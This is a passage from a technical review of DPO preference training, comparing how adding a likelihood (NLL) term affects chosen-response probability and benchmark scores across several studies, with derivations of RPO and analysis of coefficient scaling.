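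*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the gradient from one pair changes the likelihood of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this "semantic spillover" as a further cause of displacement. In the theory of Razin and colleagues, training on a second prompt can also lower the likelihood of the first prompt's chosen answer, even when the two preferences do not contradict each other. Scores computed one pair at a time, such as CHES, will miss this effect.

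Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The CHES experiments ran for only 16 updates on the subsets and about 12 in the refusal training, and the score describes the model before training. Squeezing should strengthen later, as DPO pushes the rejected responses into the improbable region where Ren and Sutherland expect the worst effects. Overlap between similar responses could then cause most of the early drop in probability, while squeezing could become the main cause in long runs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis of negative gradients from DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and describes a related effect called lazy likelihood displacement.

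Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tracked the push towards chosen responses and the push against rejected ones throughout training. They took the fully trained model's answers to new prompts and measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push moved the model towards those answers or away from them. For Pythia-2.8B and prompts like those in the training data, the push towards chosen responses accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers, and the push against rejected ones had no clear effect. For prompts from a different dataset, the push against rejected responses moved the model away from the final answers early in training and towards them later. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar late shift.

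The explanation of the squeezing effect rests on an analysis of a single update, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such an analysis can mislead when applied to a full DPO run. They measured the model's final answers, not the likelihood of the chosen responses, so their results do not show which account of displacement is right. The results do suggest that a remedy tuned to the first few updates may be wrong for the last few hundred, and that the strength of the push against rejected responses should change during training. When they varied it by stage, the resulting models beat the corresponding baselines on preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

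## Adding a likelihood term in mathematics training: one gain and one loss

The NLL term that stopped the fall in refusals had already helped in school mathematics. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding it to DPO raised scores on grade-school word problems by 11 points. A few months later, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reported that the same addition lowered scores on the same kind of problem by about 2 points. The term kept the chosen responses more probable in both studies, even though scores fell in the second.

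### The loss and the gain on GSM8K

For one preference pair, Pang and colleagues minimise

L = −log σ(m) − α · log π(y_w) / |y_w|

where m is the reward difference and |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen response. The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. The rest is the chosen response's average NLL per token, multiplied by the coefficient alpha. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response while the NLL term uses an average, so the two parts are on very different scales. Lambert gives the same formula and adds that developers can use the same term when training a reward model.

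The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 training and 1,319 test word problems. The base model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to each training problem. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the recorded answer, regardless of the reasoning. Pang and colleagues added a human-written solution to the correct set so that every problem had at least one. They then formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

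| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then DPO with NLL term | 73.1% |

All the DPO runs in the table used the same pairs. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses beforehand did not make the NLL term unnecessary, since DPO then lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3%. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell during plain DPO, especially after fine-tuning, and rose when the loss included the NLL term. The margin kept growing in all four runs, so its growth did not indicate the difference in accuracy.

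Raising the likelihood of the chosen responses was not enough by itself either. Supervised fine-tuning did that and reached only 65.2%. It raised the log-probability of the rejected responses almost as much, probably because a model's wrong solution to a problem looks a lot like its right one. The combined loss raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones.

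Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. After one round of training, the models trained with the likelihood term scored 84.8% on ARC-Challenge and 17.7% on MATH, compared with 82.8% and 12.4% for plain DPO. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose slightly under plain DPO on both, so the term helped even where DPO was not making those responses less probable on average. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern on reasoning data. Late in DPO training, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing, while that of the rejected responses fell sharply.

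On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues ran three more rounds. In each one, the latest model wrote new solutions to the same problems and also served as the reference model. Accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and then 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new solutions from an improved model helped more than extra solutions from the old one. The published results include no later rounds without the NLL term. They therefore isolate its effect only in the first round, where it added 11.3 points, and don't show how much of the final 81.6% depends on it.

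They tuned alpha over 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the first round and used 1 in every experiment. They tried beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and chose 0.1 for GSM8K.

### A loss with a better-prepared model

Xiong and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output, in up to six turns. Their multi-turn version of DPO leaves the interpreter's output out of the loss, because the model did not write it.

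They fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an instruction-tuned model, for three epochs on 510,000 tool-using solutions written by another model, Mixtral-8x7B. They then ran three rounds of preference training, each with about 20,000 new prompts and 30 solutions per prompt. They also ran a smaller comparison starting from a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, enough for it to learn to call Python.

| Fine-tuning first | Preference training | GSM8K | MATH |
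|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | None | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Three epochs | DPO, three rounds | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Three epochs | DPO with NLL term | 81.7% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps | None | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| 100 steps | DPO, one round | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| 100 steps | DPO with NLL term, one round | 61.0% | 30.1% |

The term preserved likelihood. At step 200 of the third round, the chosen responses had an average log-probability of −126 and the rejected ones −222. Without the term, the figures were −166 and −350.

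Xiong and colleagues think the likelihood term narrowed the range of solutions the model wrote. In each round, the model learns from the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions, so it has less to learn from if it keeps writing the same few. With the term, the best model came from the second round, whereas plain DPO was still improving in the third. A separate experiment also suggests that variety matters. Normally, 10 of the 30 solutions came from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the latest model, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH.

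The log-probabilities are weaker evidence of narrowing. By the third round, each run was training on solutions from its own earlier models, so −126 and −166 were measured on different texts. Narrowing raises the probability a model gives its own solutions, but so does writing shorter solutions.

The loss in accuracy is also much less certain than the gain on Llama-2. The 2.2-point difference on GSM8K is 29 problems, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are independent. The difference on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance is a less likely explanation because accuracy fell on both tests, but the 11.3-point gain on Llama-2 is about six standard errors. Plain DPO had reached 82.5% on GSM8K and 49.7% on MATH by the end of its second round. If the scores in the table belong to the best model with the term, the term had lowered accuracy by only 0.8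 and 0.2 points by then, and most of the loss arose because the third round with the term did not improve on the second.

### Why the term helped one model and not the other

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the NLL term helps when the starting model substantially underfits, meaning that it has not yet learned much of what it could from the fine-tuning data. The comparison using the 100-step model supports this conclusion but covers only one round. The comparison using the three-epoch model covers three rounds, and the harm appeared mainly in the last round. They don't report a first-round score with the term for the three-epoch model, so the term could have helped that model in the first round too. It could also have harmed the 100-step model in a third round.

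The Llama-2 results also count against this conclusion. The model that Pang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the chosen responses gained 12.8 points from the likelihood term, slightly more than the original model did. The term can therefore still help after some fine-tuning on mathematics.

| | Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Xiong and colleagues, main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-it-7B |
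| Fine-tuning on mathematics first | None, or on the chosen responses | Three epochs on 510,000 solutions |
| GSM8K accuracy before preference training | 55.6% | 77.5% |
| Source of the pairs | Latest model, plus human solutions | Latest model and the one before it |
| Problems | The same 7,500 every round | About 20,000 new prompts every round |
| Reference model | Previous round's model | Previous round's model |
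| Beta | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NLL coefficient | 1, on a per-token average | Not stated |

The reference model cannot explain the opposite results, because both teams updated it every round. The source of the data probably explains little, since nearly all the pairs came from the models being trained. Neither study therefore shows what the likelihood term does with responses written by other models, and Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether such data would need the term.

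The learning rate is a more likely cause. Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse after a few steps of plain DPO at a rate of 10⁻⁶, while rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ improved it. Their best models usually came after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs. The Llama-2 runs used a higher rate and ran for up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs. The rates are not directly comparable, because one that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may not suit a model ten times larger. Still, plain DPO damaged the fine-tuned Llama-2 model but not the fine-tuned Gemma model.

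The NLL term adds imitation to DPO, and both papers also tested imitation alone. They used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses for Llama-2 and RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on only its own correct solutions, for Gemma. The table gives every change in percentage points, after one round for Llama-2 and up to three for Gemma.

| Test and base model | Imitation alone | DPO alone | Effect of adding the NLL term to DPO |
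|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-70B-Chat | +9.6 | +6.2 | +11.3 |
| MATH, Llama-2-70B-Chat | +4.3 | −0.1 | +5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-70B-Chat | +2.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned Gemma | +1.7 | +6.4 | −2.2 |
| MATH, fine-tuned Gemma | +1.2 | +5.1 | −1.7 |

The likelihood term generally helped most where imitation alone helped most, and hurt where further imitation would have helped little. Five comparisons from two papers are too few to establish a rule, and the fine-tuned Llama-2 model does not fit the pattern. Doubling the imitation data raised that model's score only from 65.2% to 66.9%, yet adding the term to DPO gained 12.8 points. Plain DPO had made the model worse, and the term more than made up for the loss.

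Adding the likelihood term seems worthwhile in two cases: if the model still has a lot to learn from imitating the chosen responses, or if DPO is damaging the model at the learning rate and training length used. Neither applied to the Gemma model after three epochs of fine-tuning. A developer can check for both with a short run of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses and a short run of plain DPO.

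### How much weight the term carries

The last row of the comparison between the two studies may matter as much as the others, because Xiong and colleagues do not state their NLL coefficient or whether they divided the term by response length. Their term may have been too strong. Liu and colleagues justify a likelihood term theoretically, but the term's strength in practice depends on how the code scales it.

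Adding the gradient of the NLL term to the DPO gradient gives a descent step in the direction

[β · σ(−m) + a] · ∇log π(y_w) − β · σ(−m) · ∇log π(y_l)

Here a is alpha if the NLL term sums over tokens, and alpha/|y_w| if it averages over them. The bracketed term is the combined weight on the chosen response's log-probability. DPO's part of this weight shrinks as the reward difference m grows, while a stays constant throughout training.

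Cho and colleagues derive this weight for a summed term. They conclude that at a beta of 0.1 and an alpha of 1, the NLL part is at least ten times as large as DPO's part. This is correct for a summed term, because the NLL part is 1 and DPO's part is always below 0.1 (σ is below 1). At the start of training, m is zero and DPO's part is 0.05, so the ratio is 20. At a reward difference of 5, the ratio is about 1,500.

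The loss of Pang and colleagues uses an average, which changes the result completely. With a 200-token response, the NLL part is 1/200, or 0.005, and DPO's initial 0.05 is ten times larger. The two parts are equal when σ(−m) = 0.05, which is at a reward difference of about 2.9. In general, the NLL part overtakes DPO's part at

m = ln(β · |y_w| / α − 1)

| NLL term, with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1 | NLL part of the weight | Ratio to DPO's part at the start | Reward difference at which the NLL part overtakes |
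|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | 1 | 20 | Always larger |
| Averaged over 20 tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged over 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Averaged over 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Averaged over 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.02 | 4.6 |

A reward difference of 2.9 means that the implicit rewards already give the recorded preference a probability of 95%. An averaged term therefore mostly affects pairs that DPO has nearly learned to rank, with little influence on those it is still learning. The nearly learned pairs then receive what amounts to supervised fine-tuning for the rest of training. This could explain why the term harmed the Gemma model late in training, since that model had already had plenty of supervised fine-tuning.

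A small weight can still be enough to stop the chosen response from losing probability. With g_w and g_l as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one small step of plain gradient descent raises the chosen response if

a > β · σ(−m) · (g_w·g_l / ‖g_w‖² − 1)

At the start of training, the likelihood term prevents the 200-token chosen response from losing probability only if g_w·g_l is less than 1.1 times ‖g_w‖². This limit rises to 2 times ‖g_w‖² at a reward difference of 2.9, and to about 8.5 times at a difference of 5. A chosen response could therefore lose probability early in training and regain it later, even with alpha unchanged. With the same alpha, a summed term would prevent the loss from the first step for inner products up to 21 times ‖g_w‖².

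Cho and colleagues worry that a dominant NLL term would pull the model away from the reference model and make it overfit. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1. The probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, and when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. But plain DPO moved further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 372, compared with 347 when the NLL term was included. The model would also overfit with almost any coefficient after a hundred passes over a tiny dataset, because the NLL term does not weaken as training continues.

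In a more ordinary run, the same base model was trained for one epoch on a reasoning dataset after supervised fine-tuning. It scored 26.91% on GSM8K with the likelihood term and 27.45% without it. The difference is about seven problems, which is far too small to show that the term did harm.

### One coefficient, several meanings

The alpha value in a training recipe is hard to interpret without knowing what the software averages. *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes two settings in NVIDIA's training library, one for averaging log-probabilities in the preference loss and another for averaging them in the likelihood loss. The table shows the initial weights on a 200-token chosen response for each combination of these settings, with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1.

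| Preference loss | NLL term | DPO's part | NLL part | Ratio of NLL to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| Summed | Averaged | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Averaged | Summed | 0.00025 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 0.00025 | 0.005 | 20 |

Averaging both parts restores the ratio of 20. A developer who averages both for consistency therefore makes the likelihood term 200 times stronger relative to DPO than it was in the GSM8K experiment. Developers who average the preference loss often also raise beta, which lowers the ratio.

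The coefficient has also changed its place in the formula. For version 0.9.4 of TRL, a popular open-source training library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes the setting "rpo_alpha" as a weight on the DPO loss, which is added to the supervised loss. If so, raising the setting makes the likelihood term relatively weaker, whereas raising alpha in the published formula makes it relatively stronger. The two formulas agree only when the coefficient is 1. The current Hugging Face documentation avoids the ambiguity by treating the supervised loss as a separate component with its own weight.

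An alpha of 1 has still become customary. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a model for judging other models' answers, reused the loss of Pang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its developers tried alphas of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. They did not try 0, so their search gives no evidence that the model needed the likelihood term.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches combining DPO with a likelihood term for reasoning, with a weight of 1.0 on each loss in TRL. It says this helps because the chosen response may be so unlike the model's own writing that DPO does not teach the model to produce similar reasoning. This cannot be the main reason for the gain on GSM8K, where the model had written almost all the chosen responses.

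### Iterative training for chat

Outside mathematics, the term's effect has also depended on the rest of the loss. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained chat models over repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new prompts and responses, and a separate reward model, PairRM, ranked the responses. Scores improved from round to round, but the answers grew much longer.

They suspected that plain DPO handles a model's own responses badly because the chosen and rejected responses are so similar. Mistral-7B-Instruct's own pairs scored 0.86 for similarity, compared with 0.64 for responses from a mix of other models. The average log-probabilities of its chosen and rejected responses were also nearly equal, at −107.8 and −110.4.

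Their modified loss multiplies the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses by a factor slightly above 1 (1.02 to 1.07 in their search). This requires a larger margin when the chosen response is already more probable under the reference model, and a smaller one when the rejected response is. Training with this loss produced much shorter answers than SimPO, a rival method. It lowered the log-probabilities of both responses but still performed competitively, so a drop in the chosen response's log-probability again did not mean worse output.

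Shen and colleagues then added a length-normalised NLL term to both losses, using Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, a 12-billion-parameter model. The term made only a marginal difference to plain DPO. With the modified loss, it largely stopped the decline in likelihood, and performance clearly improved in comparisons between answers of similar length.

The marginal result is unsurprising given the weights of the two terms. Mistral-7B-Instruct's self-generated responses were probably about 400 tokens long, judging by their average log-probability divided by its per-token value. If Mistral-Nemo's responses were about as long, the coefficients tried with plain DPO, from 0.2 to 0.6, would give the NLL term only 1% to 3% of DPO's initial weight at a beta of 0.1.

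It is harder to explain why a likelihood term of about the same size mattered so much with the modified loss. Shen and colleagues credit the term with stabilising the model's output distribution, but the two losses differ only in the margin they require for each pair. The modified loss raises that margin most for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, so training on those pairs keeps lowering the likelihood of the rejected response for longer than it would under DPO. The likelihood term may therefore have mattered more because the modified loss does more damage than DPO without it.

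## Regularized Preference Optimization: a theoretical case for the likelihood term

In the mathematics experiments, the main reason to add the likelihood term was that it sometimes raised scores. Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason in 2024. They asked how to train a model safely on a reward learned from too little data, and arrived at the DPO loss plus an NLL term, which they call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

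As the three-response example showed, many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and some give high scores to bad responses that no comparison covers. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues judge each model by a plausible reward function under which it looks poor, then choose the model that does best on that test.

### From an adversarial reward to DPO with an NLL term

Let L(r) be the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the dataset, which measures how badly a reward function r fits the comparisons. Let π_base be a baseline model, to be chosen later. The starting point is to find the model π that maximises

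min over r of { L(r) + η · [average of r under π − average of r under π_base − β · KL(π‖π_ref)] }

The minimizing reward function r fits the data reasonably well but gives π a low reward relative to the baseline. The coefficient η (eta) sets the balance between fit and low reward. If η is close to zero, r must fit the data as closely as possible, while a larger η allows a worse fit if that lowers π's reward. The baseline is needed because comparisons only reveal differences between rewards. In the three-response example, r gives c a low score, so π gains nothing by producing it.

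The next step exchanges the maximum and the minimum, so that r is chosen first and π second. This can change the answer, but not if the objective is concave in π, which it is, and convex in r over a suitable set of reward functions. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet this condition. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set, so for language models the exchange is an assumption. The KL penalty makes the best π for each r unique, so the model found after the exchange also solves the original problem.

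With r fixed, finding the best π is the RLHF problem from which DPO starts. Its solution is π_r, and the highest value it reaches is β log Z. That leaves

min over r of { L(r) + η · [β log Z − average of r under π_base] }

Finally, replace r(y) with β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, as in the derivation of DPO. L(r) becomes the DPO loss, log Z cancels inside the bracket, and the part containing π_ref is a constant. Writing the trainable model π in place of π_r gives the RPO loss:

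DPO loss + η · β · (average NLL under π of responses sampled from π_base)

Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline, so the second part is the NLL term, summed over tokens, with alpha equal to ηβ. This term needs almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates the log-probability of the chosen response. The theory also allows other baselines. With the reference model as the baseline, the second part would be ηβ times the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), plus a constant.

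The derivation also offers a way to interpret likelihood displacement. Since β log Z is the highest reward any model can reach under r after subtracting the KL penalty, the last bracket measures how much a model could improve on the chosen responses under r. After the substitution, this improvement equals −β times the average log-ratio of the chosen responses. If a chosen response has lost 20 units of log-probability at a beta of 0.1, the trained model's expected reward under the implied reward function, minus the KL penalty, is 2 higher than the reward of that response.

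Comparisons between chosen and rejected responses contain little evidence about what would be better than the chosen ones, so a large implied improvement over them is suspicious. The NLL term penalises such an improvement. But when the chosen responses are mediocre, the improvement can be real, and the term then discourages the model from making it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a model, N the number of preference pairs, π̂ the model that RPO finds and π* any model to compare it with. With probability at least 1 − δ,

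J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π*‖π_ref)] / (4√N)

The bound on the gap to the competing model therefore shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as much data roughly halves it. Rewards range from 0 to R. The factor ι is the square root of log(M/δ), where M is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class.

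C measures how well the data cover the competing model, π*. Each candidate reward function has an error in estimating how much better π* is than the baseline, and a typical error on the pairs in the dataset. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across these functions. If C is modest, a reward function that is accurate on the dataset is also accurate about π*. The data need to cover only the competing model, so the result can hold even when bad responses are uncovered. If the data do not cover a good model, C is very large for that model and the bound is almost uninformative.

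The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the pairs are independent, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Real runs stop after an epoch or two. On a new set of prompts, the bound grows by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in that set and its frequency in training. Liu and colleagues argue that this ratio is acceptable for their benchmarks because the two sets of prompts overlap when their 1,536-dimensional embeddings are projected onto two dimensions. This is weak evidence, since the prompts could still be far apart in the other dimensions.

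The bound is too loose to predict the quality of an actual model. With 60,000 pairs, a maximum reward of 5, and C and ι both set to an unrealistically favourable 1, the first part of the bound is about 112, although the true gap can never exceed 5. The theorem supports the form of the loss and the rate at which more data help.

The theorem puts no limit on how far the likelihood of the chosen responses can fall, because it concerns only average reward. It also doesn't give a usable η. The proof sets β to 1/√N and η to √24 · ι / ((1 + e^R)² · √N), but nobody knows R or ι for a language model. The scaling is still informative, because the product ηβ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A developer with a hundred times as many pairs should therefore use about a hundredth of the NLL coefficient, whereas the customary alpha of 1 stays the same whatever the size of the dataset.

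### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, with and without the likelihood term. For Zephyr-7b-beta, they started from Mistral-7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. For Zephyr-7b-gemma, they started from Gemma-7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, then trained for two epochs on a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs.

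They chose an η of 0.005 for both runs by comparing results on held-out data, and kept all other settings the same as for DPO. The published settings also list an "eta" of 0.01 for the first run and 0.05 for the second, probably a misprint for beta.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often, over 805 questions, a preview version of GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to its own. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

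| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based, before preference training | 5.09 | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-based, DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-based, RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Zephyr-7b-beta as released | 7.20 | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-based, before preference training | 7.27 | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-based, DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% | 13.7% |
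| Gemma-based, RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| Zephyr-7b-gemma as released | 7.72 | 14.8% | 12.1% |

RPO scored higher than DPO every time, but the differences are small. The Mistral-based gains on AlpacaEval are one to two standard errors, and the Gemma-based gains are negligible. The released Zephyr-7b-beta was also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, yet it scored 8 points below the new DPO run on the length-controlled measure, so training details unrelated to the NLL term evidently matter more than the term does. GPT-4 also compared answers to 150 held-out prompts from each preference dataset. It preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for the Mistral-based models and 54% for the Gemma-based ones, but either result could easily be due to chance.

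The likelihood results are clearer, although Liu and colleagues give them only as plots. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell continually under DPO and was notably higher under RPO in both runs. They say that the likelihood term alleviates the fall, not that it prevents it.

The theoretical weighting gives the likelihood term little influence at first. The term contributes ηβ to the weight on the chosen response, while DPO contributes β · σ(−m), so the ratio between them is η/σ(−m) and beta cancels. With η at 0.005, the NLL part starts at 1% of DPO's part and exceeds it only when the reward difference passes 5.3. If the code instead multiplied the NLL by η alone, the starting ratio would be 100% in the first run and 20% in the second, assuming betas of 0.01 and 0.05. A developer copying "η = 0.005" should check which weighting the software uses.

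For mathematics, reasoning and coding, Liu and colleagues retrained the Gemma-based model with different software. This time they averaged the NLL over the tokens of the chosen response and gave it a coefficient of 0.2.

| Test | Before | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
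| MBPP Plus | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The gain of 4.6 points on GSM8K is about 61 problems, or 2.4 standard errors. It fits the pattern in the mathematics experiments, where the likelihood term helped when DPO alone was adding little. This evaluation is not a repeat of those experiments, because the preference data were general and the models answered without worked examples or step-by-step prompting.

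### The term as a constraint on likelihood

A simpler argument for the same loss needs no adversarial reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, start from a constrained problem: minimise the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of the chosen responses at or above some level c. The standard way to handle a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian

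DPO loss + λ · (average NLL of the chosen responses + c)

For a fixed λ, the λc part is constant, so the objective is the DPO loss plus an NLL term weighted by λ. In this reading, the DPO loss widens the margin between chosen and rejected responses, while the NLL term helps keep the chosen responses likely.

In practice, developers choose λ, and c is the average log-probability that the trained model ends up with. A model that minimises the combined loss has the lowest DPO loss of any model with at least that average. For neural networks, however, some values of c may not correspond to any λ. A fixed λ also keeps pushing the likelihood up after it is high enough, whereas a true constraint would stop having any effect. Because the constraint applies to an average, some chosen responses can lose a lot of probability while others gain it.

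Wang and colleagues needed the likelihood term when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pick random integers from a given range. They used about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, with the preferred group drawn from a uniform distribution and the rejected group from an uneven one. Without the likelihood term, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range. Comparing groups can train the model to spread its probability more evenly, but it doesn't directly train the model to keep that probability inside the range. The likelihood term does, because it raises the likelihood of the chosen numbers, which were all inside the range.

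Wang and colleagues set the coefficient of the NLL term to 0.001 for their multi-sample version of DPO and 0.1 for a version with a squared loss, which trains the margin towards a fixed target. For a story-writing task, they kept 0.1 with the squared loss and used no NLL term with DPO.

### When a good answer loses by chance

The coverage condition does not rule out another kind of failure, which Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) demonstrate with small examples in *Sail into the Headwind*. Each example has three possible answers, and the model's score for each answer must lie between 0 and 1.

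In one example, one answer is good (reward 1) and two are bad (reward 0). Nearly all the comparisons are between the good answer and the first bad one. The second bad answer is compared with the good one only once and, by chance, is preferred. DPO then raises that bad answer's score to the maximum, and the model's average reward is 0.42 instead of the best achievable 0.58. The probability of such a chance result is at least 10%, however large the dataset. Three other methods, including one that adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, also fail on examples of this kind.

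Rashidinejad and Tian do not list DPO with an NLL term among the methods that fail this way. They prove that their own method, which also contains an NLL term, finds the best model in this example once η exceeds about 4.7/N. The same calculation works for RPO. The lucky answer is a tiny fraction of the chosen responses, so imitating them lowers its probability, which is the protection Liu and colleagues set out to provide.

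The likelihood term does not help when the good answer is rare in the comparisons. Suppose the initial model gives the only good answer a probability of 58%, and almost all the comparisons are between the two bad answers. The good answer appears once and loses by chance. DPO with an NLL term then lowers its probability to 33%, for every value of η. Raising η only strengthens the push toward the bad answers, because they make up nearly all the chosen responses.

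This does not contradict the theorem of Liu and colleagues, since the data barely cover the good answer. The situation is realistic, because in most preference datasets each response appears in one comparison, and a developer may well start from a model that writes better answers than the dataset contains. But real models also learn from similar prompts, an effect the examples leave out, so one unlucky label should do them less damage.

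Rashidinejad and Tian also object to the KL(π*‖π_ref) term in the theorem, because it weakens the bound as the competing model moves away from the reference, even if the data cover that model well. Their method, POWER, replaces the KL penalty with a form of entropy weighted by response length, so the corresponding term grows only with the logarithm of the maximum length times the vocabulary size. The resulting loss has no reference model. It compares average log-probabilities per token, adds a small margin that depends on the two lengths, and keeps a length-averaged NLL term. A further version, POWER-DL, adjusts the preference labels during training so that rarely compared pairs have less influence.

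They tested these methods on Llama-3-8B in four settings. The "base" settings took a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on existing preference data. The "instruct" settings trained the instruction-tuned model on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. In the base settings, HelpSteer2 supplied about 7,000 pairs and UltraFeedback about 61,000. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, another benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

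| Setting | DPO | DPO with NLL term | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 7.9 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9 / 29.6 | 39.9 / 27.0 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5 / 13.3 | 19.1 / 9.5 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2 / 38.4 | 46.0 / 39.0 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

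Adding the NLL term to DPO lowered both scores in three settings and raised both in the fourth. The UltraFeedback base setting is close to Liu and colleagues' Mistral-based run, with the same preference data and a similar first stage of fine-tuning. But the term lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.4 points in this setting and raised it by 2.1 in theirs. The base models differ, and the strength of the term may differ too. Rashidinejad and Tian give the summed NLL a weight of 1 in their list of objectives but ηβ in their proof. A weight of 1 would be at least 200 times the weight Liu and colleagues used.

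POWER contains a likelihood term, so its success is not an argument against such terms. Rashidinejad and Tian report that the term contributes to the results, but it is hard to say how much. SimPO also averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference model, but it lacks the likelihood term. It scored 25.4% on AlpacaEval in the HelpSteer2 base setting, already well above DPO. POWER clearly beat SimPO there and in the UltraFeedback instruct setting, but the two were close in the others. On GSM8K, SimPO sometimes made the model much less accurate than it was before preference training, while POWER-DL maintained its accuracy or improved it by up to 7 points.

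## Penalties that allow a limited fall in likelihood

An NLL term pushes up the chosen response's likelihood throughout training, even if it has not fallen. A one-sided penalty acts only when the response's log-probability drops below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the preference loss unchanged. The threshold can be the reference model's log-probability, which penalises any fall, or a slightly lower value, which allows a small one.

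### DPO-Positive

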